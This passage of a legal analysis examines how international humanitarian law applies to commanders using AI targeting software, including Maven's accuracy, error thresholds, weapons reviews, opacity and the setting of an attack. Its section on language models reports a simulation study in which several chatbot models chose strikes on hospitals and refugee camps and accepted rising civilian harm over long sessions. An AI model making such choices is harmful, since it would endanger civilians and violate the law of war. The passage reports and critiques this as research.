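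The United States has also described the required effort in weaker terms. Its 2015 manual called it a standard of "due regard or diligence, not an absolute requirement to do everything possible", and added that "wanton disregard" for civilian casualties is clearly prohibited. The study group found the standard somewhat controversial and the addition almost pointless, because wanton disregard implies that the attacker took no precautions at all. "Due regard or diligence" is close in tone to "appropriate care". An American officer who learned the law from that manual could easily take the two for the same standard, while other countries would expect both to require more.

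### Where the match fails

Appropriate care applies earlier than Article 57 because Measure E covers the development of military AI, long before anyone plans an attack. A team that trains a targeting program on poor data has failed to exercise appropriate care but has not yet violated any of the duties on attacks. Constant care may apply a little earlier than those duties, since Jenks and Liivoja would extend it to the design of autonomous vehicles, but the treaty's phrase "in the conduct of military operations" hardly fits peacetime software development. States have a separate legal duty to review new weapons before using them. Jensen describes this review as the point at which states must establish that an autonomous weapon can comply with the rules. The duty falls on the state and doesn't require any particular engineer to be careful.

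The standard also covers more kinds of harm than Article 57, which exists to spare civilians. If an autonomous weapon fires on friendly ships or starts a battle that no commander wanted, the commander who used it may have shown a serious lack of appropriate care without breaching the article. The same is true if a payroll program stops paying soldiers, although a commander is unlikely to be prosecuted for that under either standard.

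In other respects the law is stricter. It is binding, unlike the Political Declaration, and it requires specific acts, such as warning civilians and choosing the less harmful target, that neither the Declaration nor the care clause of Directive 3000.09 mentions. Article 57 applies whether a machine fired the weapon or only suggested the target. An American commander who orders a strike recommended by software that the directive's care clause doesn't cover must still take all feasible precautions under customary law.

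## What must a commander know about how the system works?

A reasonable commander must make reasonable use of the available information, including information about the software when software finds or proposes the targets. *Algorithmic fog of war* (2021), by Kwik and Van Engers of the University of Amsterdam's law faculty, says that a commander needs a "reasonable understanding" of how a weapon will work in the situation at hand, enough to estimate whether using it will lead to an indiscriminate or disproportionate attack. The commander does not need an engineer's understanding, but must at least know what the developers built the system to do, which data they trained and tested it on, what mistakes it makes and how often, how old its information is, and how it handles doubtful cases.

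### West's five questions

West offers a good starting list. Before relying on AI for targeting decisions, she writes, a commander must know:

1. how many of the people and objects on the battlefield have a doubtful status as military targets;
2. how well the system can tell combatants from non-combatants, and military objects from civilian ones;
3. how often someone updates the data behind its targeting decisions, and how it weighs new information against old;
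4. how strongly its programming favours holding fire when a target is ambiguous;
5. whether its users can program it to spare certain lawful targets, such as a school that enemy troops have occupied, when the rules of engagement protect them.

How good the software has to be depends on how many people and objects in the area have doubtful status. The system's ability to distinguish military from civilian matters both for the principle of distinction and for the choice of means under Article 57. West derives a strict test from these rules. A commander may rely on a system only if it can tell military from civilian, and estimate civilian harm and military advantage, at least as well as the available staff could in that situation. A commander who relies on a system that fails this test violates IHL, even if the attack harms no civilian. To apply the test, a commander needs to know how well both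 the staff and the software perform.

The age of the data matters because an object is a lawful target only if attacking it offers a military advantage in the circumstances at the time. On 28 February 2026, at the start of the war with Iran, a Tomahawk missile struck an elementary school in Minab. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), the latest reporting indicated that commanders had bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence. AI's part in the strike is unclear, but software that draws on an outdated file will repeat the file's error in every proposal until someone corrects it.

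West considers the last two items on her list useful for keeping a weapon's behaviour consistent with the mission, but not strictly necessary for complying with the principle of distinction. She is right about the rules of engagement, which can be stricter than the law, but she seems to underrate the setting for ambiguous targets. Additional Protocol I requires an attacker who is in doubt to presume that a person is a civilian, and a similar presumption protects objects such as homes and schools. A commander who doesn't know how the system treats doubtful cases cannot know whether it complies with these presumptions.

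### False alarms, misses and the threshold

A program that recognises objects in images usually gives each object a score for how well it matches a category such as "rocket launcher", and reports a match when the score passes a threshold. The program can raise a false alarm (a false positive), such as labelling a farm truck as a launcher, or it can miss a real launcher (a false negative). Lowering the threshold generally reduces misses but increases false alarms, and raising it does the opposite.

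Suppose that testers show a program 100 launchers and 100 farm trucks, and get these results:

| Threshold | Launchers found | Trucks labelled as launchers | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 170 of 200 (85%) |
| 0.9 | 60 of 100 | 2 of 100 | 158 of 200 (79%) |

The lower threshold gives better overall accuracy, but it mistakes ten times as many trucks for launchers. A commander who saw only the accuracy figures would choose the setting that is far more dangerous to farmers. (The danger grows further where civilian vehicles greatly outnumber military ones.)

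Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, assumes that armed forces acting in good faith will by default set their systems to keep false alarms low, even though this means more misses. This is a sensible default, but a commander should check that someone has actually chosen it, because a missed launcher may fire on the commander's own troops and there will be pressure to find every one. Which error endangers civilians depends on the system's task. If a system counts the civilians near a target, misses are the dangerous error, because the estimate of civilian harm leaves out everyone the system overlooks.

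A score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of being right only if testers have compared the scores with the true answers in conditions like those of the planned attack. The commander also needs to know what the system does with cases close to the threshold. Some systems may discard them or pass them to a person with a warning, as one of the US Senate bills that Just Security describes would require. If a system instead displays a weak match exactly like a strong one, the operator cannot tell which proposals deserve more suspicion.

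### What the Maven tests found

The best-known accuracy figures for military targeting software come from Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI into military work, beginning with recognising objects in images. A week into combat trials, its algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. In other early tests, the Maven Smart System correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30% in snow, Just Security reports. The system's training data emphasised deserts, and the analysts worked with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, according to the newsletter item *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*.

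These figures are out of date. The corps was already training with such software in the summer of 2020. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes an exercise that summer in which a program picked out a decommissioned tank in satellite images and, after soldiers confirmed the target, sent a message to a rocket launcher. Image recognition has improved since then, so neither the 60% nor the 30% should be quoted as the accuracy of today's Maven.

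Later public statements mostly concern speed and scale. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) took over Maven's imagery work in January 2023, and NGA's web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* says the system tells objects apart "with high accuracy". The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No-Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence* reports the agency's director as saying that latency, a measure of how quickly the models process new images, had improved by 80% in a year. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* adds that Maven has more than 20,000 active users. A commander could not learn from these statements how often the system mistakes a bus for a tank.

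The early tests don't answer that question either. A 60% success rate with tanks gives some idea of how many tanks the system misses, but not of how often it mistakes something else for a tank. The tests are more useful as a warning that performance depends on conditions. A program trained mostly on desert images may fail in snow, or when the objects themselves change. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's 2026 book about Maven, reports that Maven's algorithms also struggled with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. It adds that only about two dozen of more than 1,500 algorithms were selected for use in Ukraine in 2021–22.

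The available analysts did better than those early scores, but whether West's test rules out such a system depends on how the commander uses it. The Modern War Institute (2026) at West Point points out that algorithms can be better than people at finding patterns in masses of data without being more accurate. If a headquarters has 10,000 images and enough analysts to examine 500, a program that finds 60% of the tanks and sends every find to an analyst may help the search. If the headquarters instead sends the finds straight to the artillery, it has replaced its analysts with a less accurate program, and West's objection applies in full.

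### Language models that choose targets

Armed forces now also use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to help plan operations. Drinkall's *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's LLaMA 3.1 in 30 simulated air conflicts each. In every simulation, six copies of one model played six invented countries for 14 turns, and each copy chose up to three actions per turn from a list of 30. The list included five strikes on military targets, five on "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power plants, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps.

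All three models chose civilian targets. LLaMA did so at least once in 66.7% of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini in 16.7%. LLaMA averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, GPT-4o 1.50 and Gemini 0.90. Each simulation allowed up to 252 actions, so these choices were rare, but one attack on a refugee camp is enough for a war crime. The models also came to accept more harm, with average expected civilian casualties from strikes on civilian and dual-use targets rising from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

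The percentages do not predict what a military system would do today, because newer models have overtaken all three and none of the three was adapted for military planning. Drinkall acknowledges that a list on which half the actions were strikes may have encouraged aggression, and that the study had no human players for comparison, so it cannot show whether officers would have done better. The study's more lasting findings are that different models behaved differently in the same scenario, and that their choices got worse as the simulation went on. A commander should therefore ask which model is in the system, and whether testers ran it for as long as the staff will, since short tests may not reveal that decline. Mavi and colleagues (2025), whose work Drinkall describes, tested whether models refused unlawful targeting orders. A model could pass that test and still begin to choose harmful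 strikes over a long session.

Language models also fail in ways that image recognition does not, for instance by inventing information and sources. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) warns that criticisms of one type of military AI do not always apply to another. Likewise, the questions a commander asks about one type may not suit another. Asking about the threshold makes sense for a program that recognises tanks, but for a language model that summarises intelligence reports, it is more useful to ask which reports it used and whether the staff can open them.

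### How the knowledge reaches the commander

Engineers and testers, not commanders, evaluate these systems. Lawyers use the results to decide whether and how the armed forces may use a system, and the commander should receive that decision as clear instructions.

The weapons review is the legal part of this process. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Lawyers disagree about whether states outside the Protocol, such as the United States, must conduct a formal review, but Directive 3000.09 requires one for autonomous weapons. It is less clear whether software that only recommends targets gets the same scrutiny, although the words "means or method of warfare" are broad enough to support reviewing it.

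Because Article 36 refers to "some" circumstances, reviewers can do more than approve or reject a weapon. Kwik and Van Engers describe conditional approval, in which reviewers approve a system but attach instructions on when and how to operate it. For example, if reviewers learned that a program fails in snow, they could forbid its use in snow, and a commander could follow that rule without reading the test report. Armed forces already restrict some systems this way. According to Kwik and Van Engers, Israel used its Guardium unmanned ground vehicle autonomously only along the border with Gaza, which was well mapped and changed relatively little.

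General standards can also help. In August 2024 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) launched a pilot scheme to accredit computer vision models, aiming to set a government standard for their robustness and reliability, according to DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024). Accreditation can show a commander that a model is sound in general, but not that it suits a particular town in a particular season.

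The commander needs advisers for that. Additional Protocol I requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders when necessary, but a lawyer may not know whether tests in a desert predict how a system will perform in a forest. Someone with technical training has to answer that question, preferably well before an attack. Kwik and Van Engers consider it unrealistic to expect a thorough analysis of a system once lives are at stake.

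### Where the chain breaks

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. Kwik and Van Engers attribute this partly to a failure to pass on knowledge. The developers had not looked hard enough for weaknesses during design, so the operators did not know what to guard against.

Kwik's presentation slides, *Risks to IHL Compliance* (2026), describe other problems that arise as a system passes from its developer through acquisition and evaluation to the commander and the operator. Abstract legal principles are hard to turn into technical specifications, and many of the people who have to do it lack legal expertise. Evaluators may not know which technical and operational factors to consider, so they overlook some and communicate others badly.

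Testing may also come too late. In *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), Human Rights Watch argues that armed forces are adopting AI faster than they can test it, and that data from one conflict may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another. It reasons that an attacker who cannot foresee a system's effects cannot limit them, and so breaks the law whether or not civilians are harmed. This is a strong argument against fielding untested systems, but it does not by itself justify the organisation's call for an immediate moratorium on basing targeting decisions on any AI system, since some systems have been tested extensively for narrow tasks.

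Even thorough tests of a targeting system may fail to check whether it recognises people whom the law protects. The red cross, red crescent and red crystal mark medical and relief personnel, and intentionally attacking people or objects that bear these emblems is a war crime. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* reports that the Pentagon has no specific requirement that targeting algorithms recognise humanitarian workers and no clear standard for measuring whether they do. The article infers that the emblems are missing from the training data or treated as background noise, and that tests therefore do not check for them. Outsiders cannot confirm this because much of the data is secret.

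The omission would be dangerous because aid convoys can look military. They travel in organised columns, sometimes in armoured vehicles, use a lot of communications equipment and operate from guarded compounds. A program could score perfectly on a test that included only tanks and empty roads, yet still flag an aid convoy as military. Recognising the three emblems would not be enough, since many aid organisations use their own logos. The World Central Kitchen convoy that Israeli forces struck in April 2024 was visibly marked with the charity's own name.

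Just Security proposes pass-or-fail tests that an algorithm fails if it recommends a strike when a protected emblem is present. It also proposes requiring combatant commanders to certify, before deployment, that testers have validated the system for the civilians and aid organisations in the area. Even without such a rule, commanders can ask whether the test images included ambulances, aid convoys and ordinary traffic.

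### Does opacity alone make a system unlawful?

Many modern AI systems are opaque, meaning even their designers cannot fully trace how they get from input to output. Kwik and Van Engers argue that this can make their use unlawful, because the rules on attacks depend on foresight. If a system is opaque, testers may be unable to find its hidden weaknesses, commanders may be unable to foresee how a small change in the surroundings will affect it, and investigators may never learn why it hit the wrong target. They conclude that using a "fully opaque" system, one that offers no insight into its workings, could violate IHL. They do not extend this conclusion to every partly opaque system, and they accept that no treaty expressly bans opaque AI.

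Wood replies that users need predictability. A crew can use a missile-defence gun responsibly if it knows when the gun works and when it doesn't, even if nobody in the crew could repair or redesign it. Wood accepts that no one can say exactly what a drone will do when it maps an unknown network of tunnels, but notes that the same is true of a soldier. The useful question is whether users can predict what the drone will do in each kind of situation it may meet.

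Wood also doubts that explanations would help much during an attack. If a weapon operates without supervision, nobody is there to read them. If an operator is watching, a short explanation may omit the factor that matters, and a full one may take too long to read. Some explanations are also misleading. He describes a program that marked the parts of a dog photograph it had used as evidence for two labels, "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". The marks were nearly identical, so an operator who saw only those for the flute might have found them reassuring. Wood thinks explanations mainly help engineers design systems and repair faults.

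Wood has the better reading of the law, because the rules on attacks require a commander to foresee effects, not to describe a mechanism. Kwik and Van Engers nearly agree. They want designers to build in interpretability during development, and they cite the view that a commander probably needs to know only how inputs affect behaviour. There is still dispute over how anyone can establish that an opaque system is predictable. Suppose that a program recognises tanks partly by the sand around them, and that its designers cannot discover this. It will do well in every desert test but fail in a forest, and nothing in the test report will reveal the problem. Testers must therefore cover more conditions when a system is opaque, and a commander has less reason to trust it outside those conditions, but opacity is not in itself a violation.

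Some opacity comes from classified information, companies' trade secrets, missing documentation, or lack of time or training, rather than from the mathematics. Human Rights Watch includes all of these under the term. A state can do something about each of them, for instance by refusing to buy a system unless the supplier discloses the training data.

### Systems that change after testing

A test report describes one version of a system. Updates, retraining and changing conditions can all alter its performance, as the Asser Institute, a research centre for international law in The Hague, points out in an interview in Stories of Purpose. An update that helps the system recognise tanks in snow might also make it mistake buses for tanks more often. The commander needs to know which version the unit has, what has changed since the tests, and whether anyone has repeated them. Directive 3000.09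 requires a legal review when the department modifies an autonomous weapon as well as when it buys one.

A system that keeps learning in the field is harder to predict, because it may soon differ from the version that testers approved. Wood expressly excludes such systems from his argument for relying on predictability. He notes that some legal scholars consider them inherently unpredictable, while others think they can be lawful after a much more stringent review.

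West draws on the legal scholar Peter Margulies, who calls for "dynamic diligence". A unit that uses a learning weapon should be able to monitor it continuously, adapt it and shut it down. The unit should also test the weapon regularly to confirm that it still operates within its set limits, and review its performance after each action, which requires people to be able to interpret its choice of targets. Few units in combat will have the staff for all this. A simpler option, mentioned by Kwik and Van Engers, is to freeze the algorithm after development and accept that it will adapt less well to the enemy.

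A frozen system can still become outdated as the war around it changes. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine other civilians, seven of them children, after the US military mistook the water jugs he was loading into his car for explosives. Maven had been developed partly to detect car bombs, and Just Security suggests that an algorithm may have matched the loading of the car to an old car-bomb pattern. It concedes that nobody outside the military can know how the target was selected, so the strike is not evidence that an algorithm failed. But a commander who receives a model trained during one war has good reason to ask which patterns from that war it still treats as signs of an attack.

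## How does the target environment decide whether the system may be used?

Whether a commander may lawfully use an AI system depends largely on the people and objects within its reach, and on whether the commander has a safer way to carry out the attack. Knowing exactly how often the system makes mistakes is not enough to decide. A weapon that confuses warships with ferries endangers no ferries on an empty stretch of ocean, but it could sink one within minutes in a busy harbour.

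### Unlawful weapons and unlawful uses

In 2012 Human Rights Watch called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, arguing that they could not comply with IHL. Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, replied that the organisation had confused weapons that are unlawful in themselves with lawful weapons that can be used unlawfully. Biological weapons are in the first category because no army may use them, even against enemy troops. A rifle is in the second, since a soldier could unlawfully shoot a civilian with it. Schmitt, who then chaired the international law department at the US Naval War College, put most autonomous weapons in the second category. He considered a weapon indiscriminate in itself only if none of the circumstances in which it is meant to be used would allow it to strike military targets without indiscriminately endangering civilians.

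His main example is the Scud missile, which Iraq fired during the Gulf War of 1990–91. Scuds were inaccurate, but an army could lawfully fire them at troops in open desert. Firing them towards cities was unlawful even though the cities contained military targets, because the missiles could not reliably hit those targets. By the same reasoning, a commander could lawfully use a weapon that cannot tell civilians from combatants to attack a tank formation in a remote desert, or warships far from any shipping route. Using it on a road that carries both military and civilian traffic would be unlawful. West agrees, and gives the example of a naval battle in which only military vessels are present.

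Schmitt says that if a weapon cannot distinguish civilians from fighters, its users must be able to keep it where there are no civilians, by limiting its range, programming its boundaries or restricting how long it operates. An anti-personnel weapon that cannot make this distinction but is designed for use in cities is unlawful in itself, because its intended use includes no suitable setting.

Civilians may be present even on battlefields that seem empty, such as the sea. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that they believed was attacking the ship. A location at sea or in the desert is therefore only a first indication that civilians are absent, and a commander needs further evidence.

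The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes a more demanding task. The user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the particular target, so before activating it the commander must be satisfied that every strike it might make would be lawful, anywhere in its area and at any moment while it is active, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. This is manageable when the weapon is active for an hour over a closed firing zone, but close to impossible when it is active for a week over a province.

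Schmitt and the ICRC would both accept using the system in an empty desert, but they disagree about areas that contain both civilians and military targets. The ICRC holds that activating a weapon against enemy troop carriers is an indiscriminate attack when civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger it. Schmitt thinks that operators may program the weapon to accept a level of doubt that suits the circumstances, and that a "hot" battlefield justifies more doubt than a quiet one. He judges the result by what a reasonable attacker would do, so he tolerates some risk of error.

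### One system on two roads

An invented example shows how much the setting matters. Suppose a system flags 90% of the military vehicles it scans and wrongly flags 5% of the civilian ones. A headquarters uses it on two roads, each with 1,000 vehicles. The first is an enemy supply route that most civilians have fled, and 800 of its vehicles are military. The second runs through a town, and only 20 of its vehicles are military.

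| | Supply route | Town road |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 800 | 20 |
| Civilian vehicles | 200 | 980 |
| Military vehicles flagged (90%) | 720 | 18 |
| Civilian vehicles flagged (5%) | 10 | 49 |
| Total flagged | 730 | 67 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 99% | 27% |
| Share of all vehicles classified correctly | 91% | 95% |

Almost every vehicle the system flags on the supply route is military, but in the town the same system's flags fall on civilian vehicles nearly three times in four. The town has 49 civilian vehicles for every military one, so the system flags more civilian vehicles than military ones even though it wrongly flags only a small share of the civilian vehicles and correctly flags most of the military ones. With these error rates, most flags are wrong whenever fewer than one vehicle in 19 is military.

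The last row of the table shows accuracy, which a supplier might advertise, and it is higher in the town. It is higher because the system correctly ignores 931 civilian vehicles there, which is easy to overlook when someone reports only "95% accuracy". Accuracy alone therefore cannot show whether a commander took appropriate care. The commander needs both error rates and at least a rough idea of how much of the traffic is military.

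A stricter setting helps, but most flags in the town could still be wrong. Suppose the operators raise the threshold until the system flags only 2% of civilian vehicles, but it then finds only 60% of military ones. In the town, it would flag 12 military vehicles and about 20 civilian ones. For its flags to be as reliable there as on the supply route while it still finds 18 of the 20 military vehicles, the system could wrongly flag only about one civilian vehicle in 4,000.

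The system could still be useful in the town as a filter for analysts, since it narrows 1,000 vehicles to 67 that include 18 of the 20 military ones. But a weapon that fired at every vehicle the system flagged would attack 49 civilian vehicles along with those 18.

The supply route isn't an easy case either, because a weapon that fired at every flag there would hit ten civilian vehicles. In the ICRC's view, a commander who expects this may not activate the weapon. Schmitt's standard of reasonableness is less strict, and IHL sets no percentage that would decide the question. But the weapon would be aiming at the ten vehicles, rather than hitting them incidentally while attacking a military target nearby. On either view, the commander must take any feasible step to catch these foreseeable mistakes, such as having someone check each flag before the weapon fires.

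### Weather, deception and a changing scene

The example assumes the error rates are the same on both roads, which is unlikely. Suppose heavy rain doubles the share of civilian vehicles the system wrongly flags, from 5% to 10%, and changes nothing else. On the supply route, 97% of flags would still be correct. The share would fall further in the town, where flags were already less reliable, from 27% to 16%.

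The ICRC's position paper says that users must understand how the weapon's sensors work and whether darkness, weather or enemy countermeasures would affect them. It compares this with precision bombs, whose users already need to know whether a bomb follows a laser, which smoke can block, or satellite signals, which an enemy can fake. Terrain unlike the training data can also impair a system, as the early Maven tests in snow showed.

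An enemy will also try to make the data out of date. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that training data can quickly lose their value once a conflict begins, because each side keeps changing its tactics to surprise the other. If one side's software recognises army trucks, the other may move its soldiers in farm trucks. The first side may then train its system to flag farm trucks that behave suspiciously, which would catch some soldiers but put every farmer with a similar truck at greater risk. The position paper similarly describes a weapon meant for utility trucks carrying enemy soldiers, which might strike similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians.

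Schmitt objects that fighters have disguised themselves as civilians for centuries, and that nobody considers human-operated weapons indiscriminate just because the trick sometimes works. Banning every weapon that an enemy can deceive would also reward deception. This is a good argument against a ban, but it doesn't help a commander who already knows that the enemy is using farm trucks, because the commander must take that knowledge into account when deciding whether to use the weapon.

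How quickly the situation changes depends partly on the kind of target. A tank, a warship or a military radar is a military objective by its nature, and it will usually still be one in an hour. Other objects become targets only through their location, use or intended purpose. A civilian lorry is a target only while an army is using it to carry soldiers to the front, and a hotel may be a target only while troops are staying there. An autonomous weapon identifies targets by a general profile, such as a shape or a radar signal, and a lorry's profile stays the same after the soldiers get out. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature.

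Israel's Harpy NG, which Jensen cites as an existing autonomous weapon, comes close to that model. It is designed to attack enemy radars and can hover for up to nine hours over an area that a person has chosen. A radar is a fairly stable target, but civilians may arrive beside it during those nine hours. This stability therefore helps much more with the principle of distinction than with proportionality.

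Cities combine all of these difficulties. Soldiers and civilians use the same streets, and damage to a power line or water main can harm people far from the explosion. Commanders must count such indirect harm if it is reasonably foreseeable. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof thinks some autonomous weapons are already in lawful use, but she advises against authorising them for unsupervised long-range missions in unknown territory.

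### When the law forbids AI and when it requires it

Even in a suitable setting, a commander may not use the system if a less harmful way to achieve the same result is available. West concludes from the rules on precautions that a system must perform at least as well as the available staff. But she also concludes that if a state has software that would improve its assessments of targets and civilian harm, the law requires its forces to use it where feasible. She applies the same reasoning to an autonomous weapon that makes these assessments better than a human operator.

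She supports the first conclusion with a sentence from Schmitt, who wrote that an autonomous weapon is lawful only if it achieves military objectives that no other available system could achieve with less collateral damage. Quoted alone, the sentence makes the rule look stricter than Schmitt intended. Just before it, he explains that the human-controlled alternative must be no less likely to succeed and must not put its operator at significant risk. He adds that the rule has a "fair degree of elasticity", because it depends on what is feasible. A commander may therefore sometimes use an autonomous weapon even though a crewed aircraft would probably kill fewer civilians.

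Schmitt also sees an argument against a total ban. Suppose an attack by a crewed aircraft would be proportionate, but an autonomous weapon with better sensors would cause less harm. If states had banned the autonomous weapon, the commander could still lawfully use the aircraft, and more civilians would die. The argument holds only if the autonomous weapon would cause less harm in that setting, which nobody can establish in general.

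#### Which measure of performance counts?

West compares how well people and machines assess a target, whereas Schmitt compares the civilian harm expected from each weapon. These tests can give different answers when, for example, the target is a mortar on the roof of an apartment block. A human observer who identifies such mortars correctly 98 times in 100 would direct artillery at it, but a shell would probably kill families on the top floor. A small autonomous drone identifies them correctly 95 times in 100 and carries a charge that would destroy only the mortar. West's test favours the artillery because the human identifies mortars more accurately, but Schmitt's may favour the drone because of its smaller charge.

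Schmitt's measure is closer to the Article 57 duty to choose means and methods with a view to minimising incidental harm. But the duty to verify the target still applies, and the commander could satisfy both here by having the observer confirm the mortar before the drone attacks it. The comparison should therefore include every feasible combination of people and machines.

For a fair comparison, the system should be measured against the tired crew who would actually do the work, in the same weather and with the same traffic. Schmitt cites two cases to show that relying on people does not rule out error. When the *Vincennes* shot down the airliner, the ship's computers correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack. In 1994 two American fighter jets made a close pass by two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi ones and shot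 them down.

A commander planning an attack needs a system that meets a minimum standard, as well as one that compares well with human analysts. If exhausted analysts would be right about one vehicle in five on the town road, the system's 27% would be an improvement, but neither figure would satisfy the duty to verify targets. Some writers would rely on comparison alone. *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) argues that the case for autonomous weapons does not depend on their reaching any fixed degree of compliance with IHL. That approach may be sensible for deciding whether to ban a technology, but it is not enough for planning an attack.

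A comparison for a single strike can also miss the effect on a whole campaign. If software halves the expected harm of each strike but lets a headquarters carry out four times as many, total expected civilian harm doubles. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* (2025) cites a Washington Post investigation that found Israel used AI in Gaza to generate targets and keep up the pace of strikes after it had exhausted its pre-war list. Israel also reportedly raised the number of civilian deaths it would accept for a high-level Hamas operative from one to 15. The Israeli military says that human analysts make the final decisions and that these comply with the law. The broader duty of constant care fits this problem better than the precautionary duties in Article 57(2), which concern each attack separately, because a commander could satisfy all of those while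 the software contributed to a large rise in deaths.

#### Do time and risk to troops count?

Both can affect what is feasible, but neither automatically excuses the commander. The same magazine reports that Houston Cantwell, an American pilot, was escorting an army convoy in Afghanistan in 2010 when fighters in a town opened fire on it. Cantwell and his wingman could have dropped 500-pound bombs on the buildings, but they held back because the blasts would also have destroyed neighbouring buildings. The fire was doing little damage, and a gunship better suited to the task arrived 15 minutes later and destroyed the firing positions.

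Cantwell, now a retired general, believes that bombing would have been lawful, but that is debatable. If the pilots knew that a gunship was on its way and that the convoy could safely wait, waiting was a feasible precaution and the law arguably required it. If the vehicles had been burning, 15 minutes would have been far too long. The choice between an autonomous weapon and a slower human-controlled one likewise depends on how dangerous the delay is and how much civilian harm it would prevent.

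Schmitt applies this reasoning to reconnaissance. A commander must, when feasible, first send a drone to narrow down where the enemy is if this would make an autonomous weapon less likely to mistake civilians for fighters. Sending the drone may not be feasible if the risk to it is out of proportion to the improvement, or if it could save more civilians elsewhere.

Some autonomous weapons select and strike targets too quickly for anyone to intervene. According to the ICRC, a commander can't use that speed to excuse omitting a precaution that another weapon would have allowed. If a commander could feasibly use a slower weapon that would let a person stop the attack or warn civilians, the law may require it. If several autonomous weapons are available, the law may require one that a person can switch off.

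David Deptula, a retired American general who led air operations early in the war in Afghanistan, told the magazine that he welcomes AI tools for identifying civilians near a target. But he thinks they would not apply in a war with China, when American forces might have to strike thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day. He expects the most valuable targets, such as the commander of China's rocket forces, to be in deep bunkers away from civilians.

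This argument is persuasive for bunkers but much less so for the transport links he also mentions, since railways and roads run through cities. His point about numbers could also support the opposite conclusion. Analysts cannot search news reports, maps and photographs for signs of civilians around 10,000 targets a day, but software may be able to. If it can do so in seconds, automation makes the check feasible in a large war. An unnamed Pentagon official warned in the same article that speed raises the risk to civilians, and that Chinese jamming and spoofing could divert weapons from military targets to civilian ones.

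#### Can IHL require a commander to use AI?

The strongest candidate is software that looks for civilians and leaves the attack to people. Palantir, a data company that supplies the Pentagon, has shown a tool that searches the area around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and homes. Its sources always include the global No Strike List, a register of certain civilian facilities, and users can add others because the list may be out of date. They also choose how wide an area to search and how many checks to run. If a headquarters has such a tool and can run it in a minute, a commander who skips it will struggle to show that everything feasible was done. (A clear result proves little if someone set the search radius to ten metres.)

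The ICRC accepts in its submission that well-designed decision support may reduce civilian harm, for example by helping planners choose a weapon. It also suggests that armed forces consider building tools specifically to track civilians or recognise protective emblems. But in *Frequently asked questions* (2026), its page about military AI, the ICRC says these technologies "often increase risks" instead of making battlefields safer for civilians.

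West's second conclusion therefore seems correct, though narrow in practice. It applies only if the commander has the system, time to use it, and some evidence that it reduces mistakes or harm in conditions like those of the attack. A laboratory score from another country would not be enough. Few armed forces publish results that would let an outsider check the last condition, so a court could more easily conclude that a commander should have used a simple search tool than that an autonomous weapon would have done better than the crew.

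#### Are poorer armed forces held to less?

The precautions the law requires depend to some extent on a party's technical resources. West, following Quéguiner, notes that precautions depend on collecting and analysing information, which depends on those resources. An army without targeting software does not violate the law by working from binoculars and paper maps, but an army that has the software may do so by not using it.

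Better equipment changes only which precautions are feasible. A wealthy army therefore takes on new duties when it buys such equipment, while civilians facing a poorer army get less protection, which may look unfair to both. But the prohibitions on attacking civilians and on disproportionate attacks apply equally to all armies, and an army that cannot verify a target must hold its fire however poor it is. This minimum is important because of cheap autonomous drones. A militia may own no better weapon, so comparing the drone with the alternatives would never rule it out, but the militia still may not use it among civilians if it cannot tell them from fighters.

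### The Red Cross case against using autonomous weapons on people

The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. Its legal argument is that a person's status depends on context and can change within seconds. It is unlawful to attack combatants once they are *hors de combat* (out of the fight) because they have surrendered, been captured, or become too wounded or sick to defend themselves. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in the fighting.

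Sensors may not distinguish people who may lawfully be attacked from those who are protected. Someone stealing weapons from a military base might be a thief, who remains a protected civilian, or might be helping the enemy, but the movements would look the same. A soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may resemble one about to raise it. A white flag is also ambiguous, since some states take it as surrender and others as a request to talk. Wounded soldiers may lie still, gesture incoherently or crawl towards the enemy for help. The ICRC says that weapons unable to recognise surrender or injury could, depending on how a force uses them, violate the prohibition on fighting so that there are no survivors. The danger is greatest with swarms, which might strike the same wounded soldiers repeatedly.

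Wherever there are soldiers to attack, some may surrender or be wounded, so West's reply that many battlefields contain no civilians does not help here. Her better reply is that the law recognises fairly standard signs of surrender, such as laying down arms and raising one's hands. Designers could program a weapon to hold fire in doubtful cases, or to attack civilians only for obviously hostile acts such as planting a bomb. Writing in 2024, she concedes that, according to the literature, the technology could not yet reliably recognise surrender in a moving battle.

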